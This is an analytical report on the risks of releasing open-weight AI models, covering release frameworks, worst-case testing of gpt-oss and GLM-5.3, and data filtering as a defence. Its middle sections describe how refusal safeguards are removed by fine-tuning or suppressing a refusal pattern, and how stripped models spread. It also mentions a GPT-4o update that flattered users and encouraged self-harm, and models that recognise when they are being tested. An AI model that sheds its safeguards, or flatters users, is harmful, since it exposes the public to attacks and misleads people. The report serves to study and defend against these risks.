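Closed release also leaves a few people in charge of a very powerful technology. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier and what research they may do there.

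Konwinski's main example is a safeguard that Anthropic put on Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the Stimson Center, the service sent requests on certain risky subjects to an older model. Anthropic told users when this happened with questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but not when it suspected them of distillation. Researchers protested, and two days after the launch Anthropic began telling users in those cases too. Konwinski's deeper objection was that Anthropic had assumed it had the right to make the decision.

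Governments can use the same control. The export controls on Fable and Mythos applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because complying was too complicated. The Stimson Center warns that other countries may now avoid American models for fear of losing access to them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information.

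Poorer countries have fewer ways to avoid this dependence. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips used for AI. Organisations elsewhere can download smaller open models and run them on ordinary servers. If governments restrict open models without providing an alternative, Gomes expects users to move to smuggled hardware and less regulated providers, where misuse is harder to see. His evidence, which includes chip smuggling and employees using prohibited chatbots at work, is indirect. It shows that people evade restrictions but not how much dangerous activity would move. He also concedes that the benefits of open weights cannot be separated from their security risks.

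Some dangers of concentration resemble ordinary safety problems. If hospitals, banks and government offices all rely on one model, a single fault can affect all of them. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that threatened computers around the world because so many used the same few kinds of processor. Open models may reduce this danger because users can adapt them in different ways, although adapted copies of one model can still share its faults.

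The programmer antirez argues that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory while staff are testing a new model. He adds that one employee with access could leak a closed model's weights. He also says that open models are usually released after testing and after similar models have been available for some time. Open developers also risk accidents during testing, since they too test powerful models before publishing them.

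Concentration of power matters mostly for whether the harm that closure prevents outweighs its drawbacks, because it can lead to abuse of power, shared failures and dependence on one supplier. It also gives people a reason to doubt that closed platforms are as safe as their owners claim. The marginal risk argument is a reply to a different part of the safety case, the claim that people who want to misuse a model could not soon find an equivalent.

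Even if both arguments are right, publishing weights still removes the system-level safeguards around a model and cannot be undone. Both arguments are weakest for a model with a dangerous ability that no available model has, because there is no substitute and the marginal risk may be large. The Stimson Center, which opposes long-term restrictions, concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Giving everyone a model that can help make a biological weapon would do little to protect them from a company with too much power, and it would create many more possible attackers.

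Open weights also only partly remedy concentration. Training a frontier model still costs billions of dollars, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. Konwinski himself rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons, with public and philanthropic funding, that would give independent scientists advanced models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. antirez wants an international safety body because he does not think a company should be the only judge of its own model's safety. A government could adopt either proposal and still keep a few dangerous models closed, as long as their developers did not decide alone how to control them.

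## The case for deciding release model by model

Some people think developers should test each model and then choose a release channel that suits it, with neither closed platforms nor open weights as the default. A developer could make a weak model's weights available for download immediately. It might offer a stronger model to vetted researchers first and then through a hosted service, and it might never release a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

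The framework by Tse and colleagues explains in detail how to make that choice. Three of its eight named contributors are from Z.ai, an open-weight developer. Z.ai had a commercial reason to want open and closed models treated equally, yet it endorsed stricter treatment of open ones. But the company is also vouching for its own work, because the framework's example of a well-handled release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

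The framework applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the best available, so most open releases fall outside it. It covers misuse and accidents, but Tse and colleagues left out the risk of losing control of an AI system because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

### Four dimensions of risk

Tse and colleagues assess a release along four dimensions. The first is the deployment environment, meaning the setting where the model runs and the rules and oversight that apply there. A closed provider can set the same limits for all its customers, but an open model may end up in a bank, a clinic or an unregulated hobby project, under the laws of many countries.

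The second is the threat source, or whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It includes software failures and honest mistakes as well as criminals. The framework sorts the people who might use an open model into four groups:

- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone but can copy published tricks for getting past refusals;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine;
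- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build tools around it;
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to the developer's own.

The third dimension, enabling capability, is what the model can do without added safeguards. The framework focuses mainly on bottlenecks, the abilities a person must have to carry out a particular harm. For example, a criminal may be able to find flaws in software but not turn them into working attacks. A model that supplies that missing ability is more dangerous to the public than one that finds flaws a little faster.

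The last dimension is societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. It improves when companies that synthesize DNA screen their orders, or when software firms fix flaws quickly. Open weights can improve it too, because defenders can run and adapt the models themselves.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb, so a release that is too dangerous this year could become acceptable once defences improve. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" of the dimensions rather than giving a formula for adding them up, so two careful developers could easily disagree about the same model.

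### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open models for two reasons. First, a closed provider can assess its model with the safeguards that customers will encounter, while an open-weight developer has to consider what the most capable outsider could make the model do by modifying its weights. Second, an open-weight developer cannot choose which users get access, because publishing the weights gives the model to all four groups at once.

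Tse and colleagues do not quantify how much lower the threshold should be, and the right margin depends on what the developer measures. They compare a closed model as its provider runs it with an open model as its developer releases it, refusals intact. If the developer removes the refusals and trains the model for misuse before testing it, the result already reflects much of what an outsider could add by modifying the model. A smaller margin would then be enough, although some margin still makes sense because nobody can ban the users of a downloaded model.

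The framework allows the threshold to rise over time if the many people studying open models become good at finding and handling threats.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework's warning system comes from a companion document by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome in a field such as hacking or biological weapons. A yellow line is an early sign that a model is approaching a red line. After testing, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

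| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone has stripped the model or trained it for misuse | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Releases the model in stages, limits it to approved users, or hosts it while still assessing the weights |
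| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A closed developer can keep selling a yellow-zone model with system-level safeguards in place, whereas an open-weight developer has to rely on protections built into the model or applied by the companies that host it.

How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them should go through standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This keeps the burden on small developers low, but a model's distance from the frontier doesn't measure how dangerous it is. If the best closed models become very dangerous, a model well below them could still help someone do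 serious harm. Under the framework, developers would partly address this by periodically reviewing whether a series of individually acceptable releases has changed where the threshold should be.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before releasing it show what testing for a green zone might involve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers played the part of a capable attacker, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

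They trained the model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in two fields. In biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. In cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

The researchers then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. It scored below o3 overall in both fields, and OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" danger level in both. It had at most a small advantage over the open models in biology, and on most biology tests an existing open model came close to it without any training for misuse. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

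The comparison with the other open models, if anything, overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. OpenAI had trained its own model for misuse but tested the others largely unmodified, and an attacker could have trained those too. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because it depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly and on a danger threshold that OpenAI uses for its closed models. Tse and colleagues would want a lower threshold for open weights, though OpenAI partly made up the difference by testing an altered model.

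OpenAI probably knew more about training its own model than almost anyone who might misuse it, so the test was demanding. It still could not establish an upper limit on what the model could be trained to do, since a later attacker may have better training methods or data. Tse and colleagues warn that testing in general is getting harder because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

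### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes the company's statement on its staged release. Selected security partners would get access first, then the company would widen access to the hosted model, and finally it would release the complete weights.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai planned to hold back its new model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The company reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users.

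Interconnects and SiliconANGLE both reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service, as well as the security partners, could use GLM-5.3 from the start of those two weeks. Perhaps the subscribers had a filtered version while the partners tested one with fewer restrictions. That would still have given the company some control, but less than the statement suggests.

At launch, Z.ai published the model's scores on three tests of hacking ability. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives them alongside the scores of its predecessor, GLM-5.2:

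| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Share of 1,507 tasks solved that involve known software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Average progress towards a working attack, over 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Attack-writing tasks completed in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |

Z.ai ran these tests itself, and The Standard noted at the time that nobody had verified the results independently. The tests measure what the model can do, but someone deciding on a release needs to know more than that. The model card contains no results from the security partners' evaluation, no measure of how well the refusals hold up, and no scores for a version with the refusals removed. OpenAI had published scores for such a version of gpt-oss a year earlier.

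The weights were on Hugging Face by early September, when the download page showed 410,074 downloads (not unique users) over the previous month. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that allows almost any use.

Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite Z.ai's statement of 14 August, which described the company's plans. The weights did come out after the promised delay, so Z.ai kept to the sequence it had announced. But without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

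Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, and Wagner advised on it, but no earlier case has come up.

The benefit of the delay is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their strongest hacking tools to registered organisations, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts their permanent restrictions with Z.ai's temporary ones. A staged release eventually makes the same file public as an immediate release would. It reduces the risk only if, in the meantime, testers find that the model is less dangerous than it looked, the developer improves it, or defenders repair the flaws the model can find.

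Z.ai did some work on repairs and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. According to Axios, the company claimed that GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. But two weeks is a short time for everyone who uses such software to install the repairs. Interconnects doubted that the precautions would matter much once the weights were public, and called for governments or industry groups to prepare software makers on a much larger scale.

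### Developers as judges of their own models

Each company made the final decision about a product it wanted to release. OpenAI published its method and results, which lets others criticise them, but nobody outside the company could overrule its decision. The framework calls for outside audits of the most advanced releases. It also accepts that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model because some tolerate more risk than others.

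*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives examples. In May 2025, Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek updated its open R1 model the same month with few restrictions, and by July the new R1 had a higher average score than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge, so they do not show that R1 was equally dangerous, and neither company published enough for outsiders to compare the two models on this risk. Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

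*Beyond the Binary* came out a few days before gpt-oss and a year before GLM-5.3. It recommends a tiered system in which developers may release a model more openly as they produce better evidence that it is safe. Government AI safety institutes would set the danger thresholds and document how to test for them. A developer might then have to present a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise claim about a model's safety to the evidence for it. International standards bodies could eventually formalize the rules, but Özcan and colleagues think these bodies work too slowly to be the starting point.

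Setting thresholds for biological or chemical weapons would require specialists in those fields. Özcan and colleagues cite two expert reports on AI and biology, one by the US National Academies and one by the research organisation RAND. Both found that current AI could not create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. The National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for tasks such as protein design, whereas RAND looked at general language models and was much more worried about how quickly they were approaching expert level. A regulator who read only one report could set a very different threshold from a regulator who read only the other.

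To bring in that expertise, Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes set up a body like the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews new chemistry that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. Institutes could also work with intelligence agencies, using secret information to design tests and publishing only the resulting guidance.

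Models in the middle tiers would go to approved researchers. Medical science already has similar arrangements, such as the UK Biobank, which gives vetted scientists access to volunteers' health data under security rules. Researchers could also run experiments on a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues admit that these systems need money and staff. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

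These proposals would give outsiders a say in setting the thresholds, but the institutes would still need the power to enforce them. In 2025, the paper found no commonly adopted standard for releasing advanced open-weight models, and its authors were unsure whether the American institute would keep working on the subject. Anthropic's later call for mandatory testing, and laws that already require some testing, address part of this problem.

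### A rival may publish anyway

If a developer puts its own model in the red zone, a competitor can still publish an equivalent. Careful testing may even make this more likely. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and argues that Chinese laboratories use the extra time to improve their models. A company that takes three months to run safety tests gives its rivals three months to catch up, and its customers see an older product next to a competitor's new one. Interconnects writes that the "lowest common denominator" determines how far dangerous abilities spread.

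The framework deals with this partly by asking for less caution when a release adds little marginal risk. This is sensible for the second developer to reach a given level, but it gives the first a lot of influence, because once one company has published a dangerous model, later developers have a reason to treat similar models as acceptable.

Deciding model by model still has some value when a rival ignores the result. Defenders can learn from a published worst-case test what to expect from open models of about the same ability. A few weeks' delay can also be useful if someone spends the time fixing the flaws that the model can find.

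Only common rules would stop a determined rival, so Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes to coordinate their tests across borders. They warn in particular against scrutinizing closed models strictly while equally capable open ones are released with little oversight. International coordination has a poor record so far. The declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI without addressing advanced models separately, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

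### When the danger appears after release

A developer can move a model from the yellow zone to the green zone by publishing its weights, but it cannot reverse that decision. Tse and colleagues write that if the developer later concludes the model belongs in the red zone, the response has to come from everyone else who distributes, hosts or defends against the model.

GLM-5.3 soon received this kind of second look. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported on 1 October that Anthropic had tested the model and found that it could build complete working attacks and that fairly simple techniques bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which had already disclosed that the model was good at writing attacks, so the danger was partly known. But the findings appeared weeks after the weights were released.

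A published model can also become more dangerous even if testers missed nothing. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stage of training. That change more than doubled the score on ExploitBench, and Z.ai says the hacking ability grew faster than it expected. Because the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, an outside team with enough computing power and suitable training tasks might have tried to make the same improvement. SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai's own training system was based on two open-source tools. If Z.ai did not foresee what more training would do to its own model, a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would probably have underestimated the effect too.

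Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after any important change in training data, training methods, model design, tools or form of release. Retesting would catch a change like the one between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 if the developer made it, but not if someone else retrained the published weights. To address that problem, they propose the lower threshold, under which the developer should leave a wide enough margin before release to allow for improvements it cannot foresee. A wider margin will also hold back a larger number of harmless models.

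After release, developers can look for indirect signs of misuse by studying how people abuse similar closed models, examining altered versions posted publicly, and sharing warnings with one another. Download sites and hosting companies can check who their users are, remove dangerous versions, or stop running the model. These measures should work best for very large models, which few people can run without a host. They would be less effective for GLM-5.3 Flash, which is less than half the size of the full model and so easier to keep running on private machines.

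## How safeguards are lost once weights are released

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the system-level safeguards remain on its servers. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and a business that wants one will run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says such tools can be very valuable, but that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

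In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

What remains is the protection in the weights themselves, which for most models means training to refuse.

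### Why refusal training is shallow

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a model acquires most of its core knowledge during the long first stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, then compared each model before and after. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions were harmless, but answering them took knowledge that would also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. They measured willingness by making openly dangerous requests and counting how often the model complied.

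Removing the refusals raised compliance with the dangerous requests from under 5% for most of the intact models to as much as 95%, but hardly changed the models' scores on the knowledge questions. The safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

Safeguards can be removed partly because refusal takes a simple form inside a model. A model represents a request as long lists of numbers while processing it. Dombrowski and colleagues build on 2024 research by Arditi and colleagues, which found that refusal depends on a single pattern in those numbers. Suppressing that pattern can leave the model's other abilities almost unchanged.

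This also helps explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can remove refusals. The information needed to answer is already in the model's weights, so the new training only has to change whether the model provides it. Adding knowledge of a subject that was missing from the original training data should take much more work, which is the reasoning behind data filtering.

### How little it takes to remove refusals

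*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse some protections. These protections come from "unlearning", further training meant to make a model lose hazardous knowledge or resist harmful changes. Unlearning is more ambitious than ordinary refusal training, so ordinary refusals are unlikely to be much harder to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues also used fewer than 100 examples when they fine-tuned the Llama models to stop refusing.

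*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. An automated judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. To avoid counting broken models as dangerous, the researchers considered only altered versions that had lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

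Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one form of tampering. Among those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special protection against tampering, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models had little protection to lose, such as a Mistral model that scored 0.64 before anyone altered it.

The 21 models tested were popular, and the University of Waterloo's announcement of the results, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026), describes them as leading models. But none had more than about 8 billion weights, and today's largest open models have hundreds of times as many. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, which scored 0.88 and 0.93. This suggests size alone gives little protection, at least up to 70 billion weights. The judge did not establish that the answers were correct, so convincing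 but useless instructions could still get a high score.

The Financial Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which The Irish Times reprinted on 25 May 2026, describes a more informal test that the newspaper ran with Alice, an AI safety group. The newspaper removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The test shows how quickly someone could remove the guardrails from one well-known model, but not how reliable that model's answers were afterwards.

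According to Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*, Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tested its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, a developer can at most make removal laborious enough that fewer people manage it, but removal took little work for the models in these tests.

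### Losing refusals by accident

People also weaken refusals without meaning to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a model could become more willing to help with dangerous requests after fine-tuning on apparently harmless data. They put the finding in their title, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

Suppose a bank fine-tunes an open model on thousands of customers' questions and the correct replies. None of these examples shows the model declining a request, so the training rewards helpfulness and does nothing to preserve the model's refusals, which is probably one reason they weaken. The bank will check that the model can explain a mortgage, but it may not check that the model still refuses to help with nerve agents.

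Hossain and colleagues have since measured the effect across many more models and found that harmless fine-tuning made them more willing to answer harmful requests, with very little loss of ability. An ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 on the harm score after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after deliberate tampering. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the effect for a typical user, because the researchers tried many variations of each kind of training and kept the most harmful result.

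Narrow training can also have wider effects than weakened refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models trained to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Unlike the bank's training data, that data was flawed, but a company could collect similar data by gathering old code without checking it.

A company that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards through fine-tuning endangers others when it publishes the model or puts it on a website. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a malicious user can then take advantage of the change, even though nobody made it for that purpose. The risk can also build up, because an open model often passes through several developers in different countries before it reaches a user, and each may fine-tune it again.

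Accidental loss of safeguards is easier to deal with than deliberate removal, because the company fine-tuning the model wants them to work. It can retest the model afterwards and put a filter in front of it. Firms that offer fine-tuning on closed models face the same problem, but they keep the altered model on their own servers and can test it before customers use it.

### How stripped models reach other people

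Only one person has to strip a model of its safeguards, because everyone else can download the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed or converted to run more easily on ordinary computers.

Some people strip safeguards from models, and mostly different people repackage the results. At least 1,055 accounts produced stripped models, and only 24% of those accounts also repackaged models. Repackagers find new releases on public pages, and some take requests. One producer published 192 stripped models, which other accounts repackaged into about 1,800 copies.

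Stripped models are hard to remove because if Hugging Face deletes the original, copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. One account responsible for 936 repackaged copies had disappeared from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs published its findings, but copies of those models were still in circulation. Three accounts had produced 52% of all the repackaged copies, so action against a few accounts could slow the supply of new ones, though it would not affect files people had already downloaded.

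Stripping a model of its safeguards used to take some knowledge of how models work inside. In late 2025, a programmer released a free tool that automated most of the work. Producers had been publishing about 89 new stripped models a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Those are his own figures, and one person may account for many downloads.

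Unskilled users can now remove the safeguards from small models themselves, so the usual assumption that they rely on a skilled team to supply altered models is out of date. It still holds for the largest models, where altering the weights takes expensive hardware and more expertise.

Most people would rather use a finished app than run a model themselves. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that were built around models stripped of their safeguards or recommended them. It classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The others could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots. It also found that 110 applications, some of which may be among the malicious ones, mentioned a connection to Telegram, where a user can simply message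 a bot.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, when models became easier to install and several months before the automated tool appeared. For ordinary users, convenience seems to matter more than the number of stripped models available.

All these counts are rough. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the files, and no humans checked its accuracy. Its count may include the same weights more than once, and it leaves out copies that are private or on other download sites. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a single search term for models with their safeguards removed, but such a search also returns repackaged copies.

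A model with the label may still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj that found models stripped of their safeguards complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The number of files is also weak evidence of how many people have used them to cause harm.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference in danger between an intact model and a stripped one the safety gap. Ideally, a tester would ask both versions for help with a real attack and have experts mark the answers. The researchers knew of no suitable test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they combined their two measurements instead:

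effective dangerous capability = accuracy on the knowledge questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

safety gap = effective dangerous capability when stripped − effective dangerous capability when intact

The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the largest about 85%. Suppose, for simplicity, that each complied with 5% of dangerous requests with its safeguards intact and 95% with them removed. The gap would be 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05), or 0.495, for the small model and 0.765 for the large one. The large model's gap is wider because it answers more questions correctly, since the change in compliance is the same for both.

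The real measurements followed this pattern in both families. Most intact Llama models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, because refusals hid the larger models' greater knowledge. A developer that tested only the intact versions could conclude that its largest model was about as safe as its smallest.

The gap by itself is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and the stripped model's own score is a better one. A model that never refuses has a gap of zero because it has no safeguards to strip. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 complied with dangerous requests much more often than the other intact models, which narrowed its gap without making it safer.

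That score is also only a rough proxy. Multiplying the two results assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the danger. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random and complied with everything would still score 0.25. A score of 0.5 is therefore less alarming than it looks, although the finding that larger models score higher still holds. The evidence also comes from only two families of models, both now old.

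### What stripping costs

Removing refusals can make a model worse at other tasks. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models, the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss was smaller in larger models, and another method of removing refusals caused almost none. When Hossain and colleagues made one Qwen model as compliant as possible without trying to preserve its abilities, its score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. The model would agree to help with almost anything, but it was probably not very useful.

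These losses are a problem mainly for careless attackers, since all 21 models could be made much more compliant while losing no more than a tenth of their general score. But trivia and exam questions don't test everything an attacker needs. A slightly damaged model might answer single questions well but make too many mistakes to carry out a long cyberattack.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. Even with eight H100 chips, Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their software to strip the safeguards from the 405-billion-weight Llama, so they had to write separate code and work on a compressed copy. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Forkast, is about seven times as large. In the 10a Labs count, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on many home computers. The models with the widest safety gaps are therefore the ones the fewest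 people can strip or run.

People can avoid some of that cost by renting access to a model. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned a model with 24 billion weights, stripped of its safeguards, and sells access to several other stripped models, one of them for 20 cents per million fragments of text submitted. A host that did the same with a much larger model would spare its customers the cost of hardware, but it would also be a visible business that the authorities could pursue.

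Others may not need to change the weights. CBS reports that Mindgard, a security company, took a week to get Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to answer requests it would normally refuse, using only carefully written instructions. Closed models are also vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Researchers have published much less about versions of the newest models with their safeguards removed. The US standards agency NIST describes its tests of Kimi K3 as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. According to Forkast, an evaluation of K3 found that its intact safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. Removing them might make very little difference for those tasks.

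Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS that every open-weight model has a version with its safeguards removed. His company sells protection for AI systems, and nobody has published a systematic check of his claim. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, more cautiously calls safeguards "probably removable for all open-weight models".

Developers could supply some of the missing evidence by testing versions of their models with the safeguards removed. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done this when checking their own models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published its test of gpt-oss the following month.

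## Attempts to build safeguards that survive modification

Refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model, so researchers have looked for protections that would survive retraining. They have tried filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, training finished models to resist tampering, confining the knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete, and encrypting the weights. Filtering has the best results so far, but the evidence comes mainly from biology and small models.

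### How much a safeguard has to cost an attacker

Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at most make the work "sufficiently onerous", as Casper and colleagues put it. How onerous it has to be depends on the attacker's alternatives. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) set an upper limit by excluding attackers who would spend a large fraction of the original training compute, since they could train an unprotected model of their own.

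Most attackers have cheaper alternatives, such as adapting an older open model, getting past a closed model's filters or paying a specialist. Let R be the lowest total cost of bringing the released model to a given level of dangerous ability, including computing, data, expert help and failed attempts. Let A be the lowest cost of reaching the same level without the released model. The safeguard is strong enough if

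R ≥ A

In that case, the release saves the attacker nothing. Otherwise it saves him A − R.

Suppose the cheapest alternative costs $250,000. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Invented release | Computing | Data and expert help | Failed attempts | R | Saving to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | $100 | $0 | $100 | $200 | $249,800 |
| Refusals that take longer to train away | $2,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $245,000 |
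| Filtered data | $3,000 | $90,000 | $27,000 | $120,000 | $130,000 |
| Filtered data, with replacement data harder to get | $3,000 | $220,000 | $27,000 | $250,000 | $0 |

The second safeguard makes the computing twenty times as expensive, but the attacker still saves almost as much as before. Filtering works much better because the attacker has to find or create the missing data. However, only the last release meets the criterion.

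R also varies between attackers. Someone who already has the missing data could recover the ability from either filtered model for $30,000. Once they upload the result, others only need to download it. The criterion therefore has to hold for whoever can recover the ability most cheaply and is willing to share it.

A can also change. If a rival publishes an equally capable model protected only by refusals, A falls to $200, the cost of removing those refusals. All four releases then meet the criterion, although none of their safeguards has improved.

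### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed public test of data filtering. The team worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted a model that lacked expert knowledge of biology related to biological weapons. To avoid handling dangerous material, they used a fairly harmless substitute, the knowledge needed to answer WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions.

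The full screening process had three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms and kept the documents that contained fewer than two. More than 90% passed at this step.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the rest for unwanted content. The program discarded any document that scored above a set threshold.

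The simple word search dealt with most of the documents, so screening took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They trained one on unfiltered data for comparison. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where the classifier cleared some of the flagged documents, so the filter removed only 4.96%. The researchers preferred losing harmless documents to letting hazardous ones through.

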